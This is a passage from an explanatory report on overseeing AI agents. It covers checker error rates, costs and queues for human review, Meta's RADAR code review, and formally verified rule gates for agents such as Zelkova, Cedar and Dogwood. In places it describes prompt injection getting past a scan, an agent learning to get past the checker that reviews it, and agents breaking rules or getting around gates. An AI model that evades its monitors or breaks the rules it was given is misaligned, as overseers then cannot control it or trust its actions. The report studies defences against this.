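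But diversity helps when the checkers are equally good. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than an equally good group whose errors were highly correlated. The gains came from models that failed on different questions, and simply adding more models did little.

Giving checkers different information may work better than using models from different developers, because one misleading explanation can lead both models to the same mistake. In auto mode, one program scans incoming text for prompt injections, while the main checker receives only the user's words and the agent's actions. The planted text can't influence the main checker directly, so an attack has to get past the scan, redirect the agent and still produce an action that looks authorized.

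Giving a checker more information can also help. OpenAI's code reviewer found more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code repository and run the code, rather than see only the proposed change. Running a program provides evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Fewer errors mean fewer joint misses even if the correlation between models' errors stays the same, though these results don't measure how much different information reduces that correlation.

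### Who checks the checker

A second AI system can check the first, but then someone has to find out how often both are wrong, which eventually requires evidence other than another model's verdict.

Gorbett and colleagues tested models without human labels by asking about pairs of opposite statements, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models each accept both statements, both have made an error, and a program can count these cases without checking the arithmetic. The count gives only a minimum rate of shared error, because the test misses models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. On three of the study's datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, but the test could prove only that 2% to 11% were.

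People can find the rest by labeling actions, but harmful actions are so rare that a random sample contains few of them. An organization needs about 217 harmful actions to measure a 17% miss rate to within five percentage points. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to label about 2.2 million random actions to find that many. Labeling only the actions that the checker allowed is no easier, since only about one in 59,000 of those would be harmful. False alarms are simpler to measure because reviewers can sample the actions that the checker blocked.

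Developers test for misses with cases they have collected or invented. These tests are affordable, but their results depend on which cases are included. The same product missed 17% of Anthropic's collected cases, 7% of the cases in Apollo's tests after improvements, and 81% of the deliberately ambiguous cases. A useful test set needs examples of the harms the organization cares about, labels from people who had time to judge each case, and some cases that the checker's developers have never seen.

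Correcting an AI checker's verdicts with human labels reduces the number of labels needed, but Kohli cites a mathematical result by Dorner and colleagues that limits the reduction. If the checker is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each combination of checker and model, because a checker that is reliable for one model may overrate another.

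Those measurements also go out of date. Auto mode's checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published the 17% miss rate, and it now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Some users can choose a different model. Changing the checker's model can alter the error rates, and so can a new version of the agent, which may make different mistakes.

The agent may also learn to get past the checker. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same model given different tasks, so the writer could learn to avoid whatever the reviewer would notice. To watch for this, OpenAI compares how often the reviewer finds useful faults in AI-written and human-written code. Code authors act on 46% of its comments on Codex's code and 53% of its comments on people's code. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates close enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened, but they acknowledge that the two kinds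 of code differ and that no direct measurement exists. OpenAI also trains its deployed reviewer separately from the automatic checks that reward the code writer, partly because a writer trained to satisfy a checker can learn habits that make later review harder.

The outcomes of decisions provide evidence that doesn't come from a model. At OpenAI, fewer accepted code changes have later needed a bug fix, which suggests that its reviewer prevents some errors. But Trębacz warned that developers were starting to rely on the reviewer and might take its approval to mean that code is safe. If they stop looking for faults themselves, they will find fewer of the errors it misses, and it will seem more accurate than it is.

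## Choosing which cases go to a person

An AI checker can examine every decision, but a team has a fixed number of reviewer hours each week, so the organization still has to choose which cases a person reviews.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris treats oversight of AI as a problem of cost. He thinks AI systems that take a great many actions, each of which a person could judge given enough time, are a more central problem than the AI people often picture, whose actions nobody could ever understand. For example, an agent might submit a code change that hides a security hole. A company would probably find the hole if it spent the whole project's budget on checking that one change, but it can afford only a small amount per change. Better oversight then means judging actions more accurately for the same money, or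 equally accurately for less.

Shlegeris accepts that cost stops mattering for actions so subtle that checking one would exceed the whole budget. But the first AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous may not be much smarter than people, in which case few of their actions would be that hard to judge. If these systems learn a lot from each example, developers might also do better to train them on fewer human judgments and spend much more on each.

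### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a case is worthwhile if

chance of harm × loss × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of review

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. It is smaller when reviewers miss more bad cases, so an organization should send fewer cases to less reliable reviewers. Suppose a review costs $2 and a bad decision costs $10,000. If reviewers caught every bad case, it would pay to review any case with more than a 0.02% chance of harm. The threshold rises to 0.04% if they catch half, and to about 0.15% if they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

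Reviewers can also overturn good decisions. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the chance that a case is wrong before and after review. Review is worthwhile only if it reduces that chance by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. If people would leave as many errors as the software did, even a free review is worthless. In the $10,000 example, suppose reviewers catch half of the bad cases but also overturn 1% of the good ones, and each good decision overturned costs $100. This adds about $1 to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold from 0.04% to 0.06%.

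More cases may pass this test than reviewers have time for. They should then start with the cases where a minute of review prevents the most loss. With invented figures for the marketplace:

| Case | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Chance the reviewer catches it | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large refund | 0.2% | $10,000 | 50% | 2 | $5.00 |
| Takedown of a new seller's listing | 20% | $50 | 60% | 5 | $1.20 |
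| Takedown for suspected counterfeiting | 40% | $200 | 5% | 20 | $0.20 |

Ranking these cases by risk alone would put them in the opposite order.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which answers to review. It used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. One queue ranked answers by estimated risk, and the other also considered how severe an error was and how easily someone could correct it. In both queues, nearly all of the 144 selected answers were wrong, which was about 40% of all the wrong answers. But the evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the wrong answers in the second queue and only about 43 in the first.

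The second queue also left more of the severe errors uncorrected. It never reached the answers that misstated how widely a finding applied, because those are hard to correct. The researchers planted the errors and assigned the scores for severity and ease of correction themselves, and no people reviewed the answers. The test shows that the order of the queue matters, but not how much a real team would gain by changing it.

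A reviewer can also know something the software doesn't without changing the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) combined an AI model's estimates for 500 chest X-rays with the readings of five radiologists. When a false positive and a missed condition were treated as equally bad, the readings that most improved the predictions also tended to improve the decisions. The study then treated a false positive as five times as bad as a missed condition, so acting on a finding required at least 83% certainty. In 97% of the cases where a radiologist and the model disagreed most, the reading now had no estimated value because it didn't move the estimate across that threshold. In the formula, "catches it" should therefore count only reviews that change the decision.

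Dissanayake and colleagues found that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how much they catch. An organization therefore has to measure what share of errors reviewers catch in each kind of case, for example by planting known errors.

### Queues and tired reviewers

A team with just enough hours for its cases will still fall behind. Cases arrive irregularly, and a reviewer who has nothing to do in a quiet hour can't save that time for the next rush. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and reviews of varying length. If u is the share of time the reviewer is busy, then

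average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

When the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 4 times as long as a review takes. It rises to 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%. For two-minute reviews, those waits are 8 minutes, 38 minutes and 3.3 hours. The wait grows without limit as the share of time the reviewer is busy approaches 100%.

Sharing a queue shortens waits. With ten reviewers taking cases from one queue, the average wait would be about 1.7 times the length of an average review if the reviewers are busy 95% of the time, and about 10 times if they are busy 99% of the time. But no arrangement works if cases arrive faster than the team can review them. Shlegeris similarly distinguishes oversight that produces too few judgments from oversight that produces them too late. Late judgments hold up the work when an agent has to stop and wait for each one.

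Each extra case can also make reviewers worse at the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching a set limit of reviews. Each review past the limit lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. In a test with 125 actions by a coding agent and a limit of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through, even though the reviewer never saw some of the dangerous ones.

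This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan didn't measure how quickly real people do. But Anthropic's testers did block fewer dangerous commands late in a session. If reviewers do tire, each review costs $2 in wages and also makes them miss more errors in later cases.

In the example of a billion agent actions, the AI checker raised about 4.08 million alarms. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take 136,000 hours, or about 68 person-years. If the agents took those actions in a month, the organization would need more than 800 full-time reviewers, who would have no spare time to keep the queue short. About 2% of the alarms were real. If reviewers caught half of those, about one review in 100 would catch a real problem, so at $2 per review, reviewing every alarm would pay for itself only if the average harm was more than about $200.

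Most alarms therefore have to be settled without people, as they are in Claude Code's auto mode. Some may need only an automatic test. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends sending each kind of problem to the simplest mechanism that can check it. Reviewing only the 1% of alarms with the most at stake would take one person about eight months.

### How Meta approves low-risk code

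Meta used to require a person to review every code change, which it calls a diff, "without exception" (Meta, 2022). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer have since risen by 51% in a year. AI agents account for more than 80% of the increase, and the share of changes reviewed within a day has fallen. Meta now uses a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to approve low-risk changes automatically and send the rest to people.

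RADAR first checks where a change came from. Some programs make one precisely defined edit throughout the code, such as replacing an outdated function. Meta can approve such a program once, and its changes then skip individual AI review. For AI agents, Meta writes sets of instructions for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. Each set has a daily limit and needs a 60-day record with few reversed changes and no production incidents (serious failures in a live service). Human authors must have a suitable role and belong to a team's on-call rotation. Open-source code and code covered by financial reporting rules always go to a person.

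The next stage is the Diff Risk Score, a model that ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident. Meta had already used it to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when some teams otherwise stop updating their software. Meta (2025) says it allowed more than 10,000 extra changes during one freeze in 2024. By default, RADAR lets a human author's change go on only if it ranks among the safest 5%. For AI agents, the limit is usually 20%, or 50% if their instructions have a good safety record. Each part of the company can set its own limits, and one effectively skips the score for changes made by software.

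A language model then reads the code. It approves a change only if every part fits a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The change must also pass automatic tests. Approved changes from AI agents take effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 code changes at Meta, reaching 25,000 reviews a day, and has added 331,720 of the changes to the company's code. Reviewing those added changes by hand would take about 28 person-years at ten minutes each. Developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high.

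### What the incident rate shows

RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of the risk score on 181,052 past changes, 305 of which (0.17%) had caused serious incidents. The half that the score ranked as safer contained 15.4% of the incidents with the model then in use and 11.5% with the best new one. Meta required human review for both halves, but the incident rate in the safer half was between about a fifth and an eighth of the rate in the riskier half. RADAR often uses a stricter cutoff and also filters by author, file and type of edit, so selection could explain most or all of the fiftyfold difference.

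The figure is also a rate per change reviewed, including changes that RADAR did not approve. If every incident came from the 331,720 changes it added, the rate per added change would be about 1.6 times as high, or closer to one-thirtieth of the rate for other changes.

The low rate still helps decide which changes people should review. Suppose other changes cause incidents at the 0.17% rate in the older data, and RADAR's changes at a fiftieth of that. A ten-minute review by an engineer at $100 an hour costs about $17. If engineers catch half of the dangerous changes, reviewing one of RADAR's would pay for itself only if an incident cost at least about $1 million, compared with about $20,000 for other changes. Skipping human review of RADAR's changes could therefore make sense even if its own AI reviewer caught nothing. This calculation leaves out smaller bugs and what developers learn from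 reading each other's code, which Adams and colleagues also see as a benefit of review.

The figure can't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. Meta would have had to assign eligible changes at random to RADAR or to a person to test that, and it did not. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer." This seems to mean that a person would have missed them too, but the experts made that judgment in hindsight. The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the typical time to finish a change by "over 330%," which is impossible, since a time can't fall by more than 100%.

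*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomized trial on Meta's riskiest code changes. About half of 15,794 changes from the top 5% by risk score were assigned an extra, well-qualified reviewer. In that group, engineers abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk cutoff. Changes took only 0.45% longer from start to finish. Because the assignment was random, the extra reviewer probably caused these differences. But the trial did not measure incidents, and engineers might lower a change's score without making it safer.

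### Sorting by whether a decision can be undone

The chance of harm is hard to estimate, but it is often clear in advance whether someone can undo a decision. If they can, the loss is only the cost of undoing it plus any harm done before someone notices. Suppose a wrong takedown causes a total loss of $20. If a review costs $2 and catches half of errors, a person should review a takedown only if it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. For a permanent loss of $10,000, the threshold is 0.04%.

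Reversible decisions are also less urgent to review, because they can take effect before anyone checks them. RADAR lets some human authors add a change immediately and have a colleague review it later. In Meta's trial, authors could clear the high-risk warning by adding a plan for safely reversing the change.

Irreversible decisions should be checked before the AI acts. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend concentrating attention just before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse. If an agent asks for approval after it has sent a payment or a message, it is too late to prevent the action. Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they examined, only six clearly showed where such checks happen, and only two clearly showed how to recover from a wrong action. The sample was not representative, and developers may have controls they don't describe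 in public.

Some decisions are only partly reversible. A company can restore its code from a backup, but it can't take back an email that an agent sent. Reversal also depends on someone noticing the mistake, which is unlikely when an insurer pays a fraudulent claim. And an agent can make other actions irreversible by deleting backups, so deleting them needs a check in advance even if it does no immediate harm.

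### Unfamiliar cases

A case can get a low risk score because it is safe, or because it doesn't resemble any past failure. Meta trained its score using changes that had caused incidents, and Abreu and colleagues warn that the score may perform worse over time.

A model can miss even familiar risks. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar model at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of code changes have historically caused incidents. In a test on data from 2024, the model caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. At those rates, if 500 of 10,000 changes were risky, the model would flag about 425 changes and miss 106 risky ones. People would review only about 4% of the changes, but about 1.1% of the unreviewed changes would still cause an incident.

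Agents are harder to score than code changes because developers build them for flexible use. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance. An agent could flag its own doubts, but its confidence is unreliable. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. They also had very different thresholds for asking a person. GPT-5-mini decided most cases itself once its expected accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%.

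The researchers then trained a small model to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of escalation, and it made the right choice almost every time. But each prompt included the likely accuracy of a prediction, a figure nobody has for an unfamiliar case. Without it, the model made one up, and its choices were right only about 84% of the time.

A safer default is to escalate any case that the software can't classify. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends holding a document or sending it to a person if its type is unsupported or its currency is unrecognized. RADAR's requirement for a 60-day record has a similar effect, because a new set of instructions can't qualify immediately. These rules don't catch new problems that look routine.

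To find bad cases that the score missed, people also have to review a random sample of the cases it cleared. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.04% of cleared cases are bad takes 7,500 reviews that find no bad cases, or 15,000 if reviewers catch only half of them. At two minutes each, 15,000 reviews take 500 hours, a quarter of one person's working year. An organization has to set these hours aside in advance, because the cost-benefit rule would never select cases whose estimated risk is below the threshold.

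## Rules enforced before a decision takes effect

Some bad decisions are easy to describe exactly, and software can block those without estimating a risk or asking a person. The simplest embedded check is a gate, a program that applies written rules to every proposed action and either allows it or blocks it. A gate always gives the same answer for the same request and data, and unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't get worse after 50 requests.

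### A gate for refunds

An online shop has an AI agent that chats with customers and can issue refunds, but only for the customer's own order and only up to $500. Customer 4417 logs in and complains about order 9083, and the agent sends this request:

refund order 9083, amount $120

The gate has one rule:

allow a refund if owner of the order = logged-in customer, and $0 < amount ≤ $500

It reads the order number and the amount from the request, the customer's number from the login system, and the owner's number from the order database. Four requests from that chat would have these results:

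| Agent's request | Logged-in customer | Owner of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $120 on order 9083 | 4417 | 4417 | Allowed |
| Refund $650 on order 9083 | 4417 | 4417 | Refused: over $500 |
| Refund $120 on order 9084 | 4417 | 5120 | Refused: someone else's order |
| Change the address on order 9083 | 4417 | 4417 | Refused: no rule allows it |

Because the gate refuses anything that no rule allows, a permission the shop forgot to write causes an inconvenience, not a loss.

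The source of each piece of data matters because an AI model can invent facts and a customer can mislead it. If the agent told the gate who the customer was, a misled agent could give the number 5120 and get the refund on order 9084. The amount can safely come from the agent, as long as the payment system pays exactly the amount the gate checked. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction. A customer's status comes from the login data, which the model can't change, while the order quantity comes from the agent and must be within a limit.

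This design dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force was studying how to protect information on shared computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks attempts by users and programs to use files or other resources. Every attempt must go through the monitor, the users and programs it controls must not be able to alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to analyze and test completely.

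A rule in an AI agent's instructions is not a reference monitor, because the model that must follow the rule also applies it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a test airline agent that could cancel a flight the customer had already taken. The developers had put the rule against this in the agent's instructions but not in the cancellation tool.

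A gate also fails if the agent can get around it. If the shop's agent had a password for the payment system, it could pay refunds directly. AWS's gate for agents covers only the requests that go through its gateway. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a tool that closes off other routes on a server. Agents write scripts in a language that cannot access the machine directly, so a script can read a log or restart a service only through operations that the tool provides and checks against rules.

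### Proving that the rules do what they should

A gate enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. Testing can't rule out mistakes, because there are too many possible requests to try. With 10 million customers, 50 million orders and 50,000 possible amounts (every cent up to $500), testing every combination at a billion per second would take about 800 years.

A solver can settle the question without trying them all. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that determines whether any values can meet a set of logical conditions at once. The shop wants to be sure that every refund the gate allows is for the customer's own order and no more than $500. It asks the solver for a counterexample, a request that the gate allows but that breaks this property. If c is the customer, o the owner of the order and a the amount in dollars, the solver looks for values that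 satisfy

(c = o and 0 < a ≤ 500) and (c ≠ o or a > 500)

The first bracket is the rule, and the second describes a violation. A violation requires either c ≠ o, which contradicts c = o, or a > 500, which contradicts a ≤ 500. No values satisfy the whole formula, so no such request exists. This proof covers every customer, order and amount, including future orders. It has to be repeated only when the rules or the property change.

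Now the shop adds a rule for its best customers:

allow a refund if the customer has Platinum status, and $0 < amount ≤ $1,000

The solver finds a counterexample in which a Platinum customer gets $20 back on someone else's order, because whoever wrote the new rule forgot to require ownership. After the shop fixes that, the solver finds another, a $750 refund on a Platinum customer's own order. The shop has to decide whether to allow this one, because the solver can't. It may be intentional, in which case the shop should change the property instead of the rule.

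### Zelkova

Amazon's Zelkova uses this method to check the access rules that AWS customers write, which determine who may use which data. It translates a policy (a set of rules) into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows, as Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova can then check whether one policy allows anything that another does not. To specify the property they want, users write a second policy, in the same language, that sets the outer limit on what the first may allow.

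In one example, a teacher's policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A looser policy lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can prove that the looser policy allows everything the stricter one does. The reverse is false, because the looser policy also lets people who are neither students nor assistants read the answers, even though the exception for students makes the policy look safe.

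Access rules can contain wildcards, which stand for any text and can make the rules so hard to check in the worst case that no known method is always fast. Backes and colleagues report that, in practice, Zelkova answers 99% of questions in less than 160 milliseconds. Hadarean writes in *One-click formal methods* that handling millions of questions a day requires that speed.

According to Amazon's engineers, use of Zelkova grew from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion in five years, which means it doubled about every three months. More recently, *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reported that a single solver, cvc5, handles about a billion calls a day across all of Amazon's uses. The AWS engine makes a billion authorization decisions a second, or about 86,000 for each cvc5 call. Checking rules takes far less work than checking decisions, because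 one set of rules can govern any number of requests.

Zelkova runs several solvers on each question and uses the first answer. Amazon had planned to replace an older solver with cvc5, but cvc5 timed out on some questions that the older one could answer, so Amazon runs both. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who works on cvc5, says that a change to its code makes it better about 80% of the time and worse 20% of the time.

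Even one new timeout can affect customers. If Zelkova can't prove within 30 seconds that a storage folder is closed to the public, it treats the folder as public, and an AWS safeguard blocks access. This is the safe choice, but it can shut out legitimate users who have changed nothing. Amazon's engineers give the example of a smart lock that stops opening for its owner.

### Ready-made questions

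At first, Zelkova's users had to supply both a policy and a specification of acceptable access, and the tool returned a yes or no on whether the policy met the specification. Few people could or would write the specification, so Amazon's engineers changed the question from "is this policy correct?" to "who has access?" The tool now derives the answer from the policy and lists short findings, such as that a named outside company can read a certain folder. A person then decides whether the access in each finding is intended.

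For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a finding that Platinum customers can get refunds on other people's orders. The shop's manager would recognize the mistake at once, even if they hadn't thought to state beforehand that this must not happen.

According to Hadarean, AWS customers can turn on such an analysis for a whole account with one click. The tool treats access within the account as safe and reports only access from outside, so it won't report an employee who can read too much. It repeats the analysis whenever someone changes a policy. People still have to read the findings, but their work depends on the number of unusual permissions, not the number of requests that use them.

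A proof about one policy also doesn't establish what several policies allow together. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a user, Ace, whose company wants to read photos stored by another company. The photo owner's policy allows Ace's company but doesn't mention Ace, so an analysis of that policy alone finds that Ace has no access. But if Ace's company has a policy that allows Ace to read the photos, the engine gives Ace access, because the photo owner has let that company pass on its access.

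Simply combining Zelkova's separate answers would therefore give the wrong result. Barnett and colleagues built a model of how the whole engine combines policies and tested it against the engine and its public documentation. The unusual cases they found led AWS to revise the documentation.

### The engine Amazon proved correct

All these proofs assume that the engine applies the rules correctly. After about a decade, Amazon's engineers found it harder and harder to be sure that a change to their authorization engine wouldn't disrupt existing customers. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how they spent four years building a replacement.

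They first wrote a specification of what the old engine did. To test their understanding, they proved 52 statements about it, including that a matching "deny" rule always overrides any "allow" rule. They then wrote a faster program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the program always gives the answer the specification requires. The program has 2,751 lines, while the specification and proofs have 11,570. A translator they had built turned the program into Java code that other engineers could read and review.

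But a proof about the program would be little use if the specification didn't match the engine customers relied on. Throughout 2023, the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, without letting it decide anything. They started with 0.1% of the samples and gradually increased this to 100%. The comparison revealed rare cases in which the specification had missed a detail of the old engine's behavior. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on a quadrillion (10¹⁵) requests.

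At a billion requests a second, a quadrillion requests arrive in less than 12 days. If those requests were a random sample, the rule of three would allow up to about 95 mismatches a year. Tests can only make a mismatch with the old engine very unlikely, whereas the proof rules out every mismatch between the new program and its specification. The proof depends on the translator and on the team's description of standard Java components, which the team tested but did not prove correct.

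Chakarov and colleagues report that the new engine took over in early 2024 without incident and makes decisions three times as fast. The proof helped with the speed, because engineers could try an aggressive shortcut and prove that it didn't change any answers.

### Gates for AI agents

In March 2026 AWS released a gate for AgentCore, its service for running AI agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gate checks each request an agent sends to a tool. Companies write the rules in Cedar, a language that leaves out loops so that every check finishes quickly. The gate also hides any tool the rules would never let the agent use.

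A solver checks the rules before they take effect. It can find a rule that never allows anything, such as one requiring a customer to have both Gold and Platinum status when the author meant either. It can also compare two versions of a rule. In an example from AWS, a shop gives discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone changes the exception to "limited editions in quantities over 200." The new version allows more discounts, even though its longer condition looks stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies.

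Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, measured how much such gates help. They ran agents on three sets of tasks with all the rules in the agent's instructions, then repeated the tasks with gates that enforced the rules:

| Tasks and model | Runs that broke a rule without gates | Tasks completed without gates | Tasks completed with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
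| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

No run with gates broke a rule. This follows from the design, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the gates enforced. More surprisingly, agents with gates completed at least as many tasks as agents without them. When a gate refused an action, it returned the reason, and the agent could often find an acceptable way to finish. The gains on the airline tasks could be due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks, but the gains on the other two sets were statistically significant.

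A better model also broke fewer rules, but GPT-5 still broke a rule in at least a fifth of runs, and in 62% of runs on medical tasks written to provoke violations. Some of the gates could be stronger. The airline gate checked that a ticket belonged to the customer by using an ID that the agent supplied, while the refund gate takes the ID from the login system.

Hong and colleagues also examined 126 requirements for these agents and judged that gates could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing an amount with a limit. The other 33 requirements concerned things like tone, made-up information and common sense.

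The 74% probably overstates what gates can do for AI agents in general. The airline and in-car requirements came from the few published tests that state exact rules, and an AI model wrote most of the medical ones after the researchers asked it for verifiable rules. The researchers reviewed 80 agent safety tests, and 68 of them gave no requirements or only vague goals. All five tests with general, verifiable rules were for agents with a narrow job. A shop can list what its refund agent may do, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that does whatever its user asks.

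Gates are also cheap to run. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which compares several ways of checking agents' tools, notes that an AI checker costs money for every decision, while rules avoid that cost once someone has written them.

### Rules about a series of actions

The refund rule would let the agent refund $400 on the same order twice, because each request is within the limit and Cedar checks each request separately. Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about what the agent has already done. A Dogwood rule can require a supervisor's approval within the last 30 minutes or limit the total refunded in 12 hours.

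These rules are easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at once, under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, all three pass, because none has finished when the gate checks the others. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers instead, makes the gate refuse the third.

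Rules about history also lack some advantages of simpler rules. The gate has to keep a reliable record of events, and a check can take longer as that record grows. AWS's solver tools can't analyze these rules, so a company can't use them to prove anything about the rules it enforces. AWS's *Temporal policies* does describe a way to test the rules before enforcing them, in which the gate logs what it would have decided without blocking anything.

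Dogwood's history covers only one session, so a customer who opened a second chat would start again from zero. The shop would do better to store the total refunded on each order in the database. The rule could then require that this total plus the new refund be no more than $500. The gate can check that rule from a single request, and a solver can analyze it. The database would have to record each refund before the gate checked the next one, or simultaneous requests could still exceed the limit.

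### Translating written policy into logic

Most companies already have their rules in ordinary language, and translating even a simple one into code can introduce a mistake. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less," but the code allows only amounts below 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A proof that no refund exceeds $500 would still succeed, so to catch the mistake the shop would also have to check that the gate allows every refund it should. Units can cause larger errors. If the refund tool counts in cents, a limit of 500 means $5.

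AWS offers an AI translator that turns natural-language rules into Dogwood policies. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the translator splits a document into single rules, sets aside any that the policy language can't express, and translates the rest. Ordinary software then checks that each translation is valid code and refers to tools that exist. If a translation fails, the AI model gets the error message and tries again.

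Passing these checks doesn't mean that the translation is right. AWS warns that "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three per customer or three per account, and either reading would produce valid code. AWS leaves the final check to the person responsible for the policy, who sees each translated rule next to the original sentence. This is easier than reviewing decisions, because a company has to read each rule only once, not every time the gate applies it.

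AWS reports that solver checks significantly improve its Cedar translations, but it gives no accuracy figure. Small error rates would matter because a policy can contain many rules. If each translation had a 99% chance of being right, and errors were independent, a policy of 50 rules would have a 61% chance of being error-free, and at 95% per rule that chance would be 8%.

Language models frequently mistranslate sentences into logic, and researchers are trying to catch more of these errors automatically. *FOL-Proof* (2026) analyzes the grammar of each sentence, derives reference formulas from it by fixed steps, and uses a solver to check whether the AI model's translation is equivalent to one of them. The method is deliberately cautious, so it may reject some correct translations. It also can't determine what an ambiguous policy was supposed to mean.

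*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks that each requirement in the original text has at least one corresponding formal rule, which can reveal omissions. *ToolGuardian* recommends having people who didn't write the rules create test cases, and deliberately adding errors to the rules to see whether the tests catch them.

In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a language model translates the policy into logic once, and a solver then decides each case. But cases arrive in ordinary language, so a model still has to turn each one into facts for the solver. When facts are missing, the system can assume the usual ones and return the most likely outcome. That may be useful for answering a customer's question about the refund policy, but a gate that controls payments should refuse any request it lacks the facts to approve.

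### Whether the refund was deserved

Customer 4417 tells the agent that the lamp in order 9083 arrived broken. The gate confirms that the order belongs to the customer and that the $120 refund is under the limit. Both facts hold whether the lamp broke in the post, broke in the customer's hands or never broke, so the gate approves the refund in every case.

A better gate wouldn't solve this, because somebody has to define the harmful actions first. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that a monitor that can see and stop every action can exactly enforce any policy that names a set of harmful actions, but "undeserved refunds" isn't a definition that software can apply. Similarly, AWS says its translator sets aside the rule that agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest, because the rule doesn't refer to any particular action or data.

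The shop could replace "deserved" with something it can check, such as a record that the warehouse has received the returned item. A gate can enforce that rule exactly, but it would deny a refund to a customer whose parcel never arrived and give one to a customer who broke the lamp before returning it. Hong and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a rule that an agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks. A gate could require the customer's message to be exactly the word "compensation," but few customers who want compensation would write only that word.

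*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested enforced rules in a simulated society of AI agents. It relies on the model's training and on monitoring to handle harms that depend on interpreting a permitted action. For refunds, then, an AI checker or a person has to judge the customer's story.

The cap still reduces how much of that judging people have to do. If the shop pays 100,000 refunds a month and 2% are undeserved, the gate may stop none of those 2,000, but the $500 cap limits their total cost to $1 million. If a review costs $2 and catches half of the undeserved refunds, a $500 refund is worth reviewing only if it has more than a 0.8% chance of being undeserved. A $50 cap would raise that threshold to 8%, but the agent would have to pass every larger refund to a person.

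## Proofs and records that a machine can check

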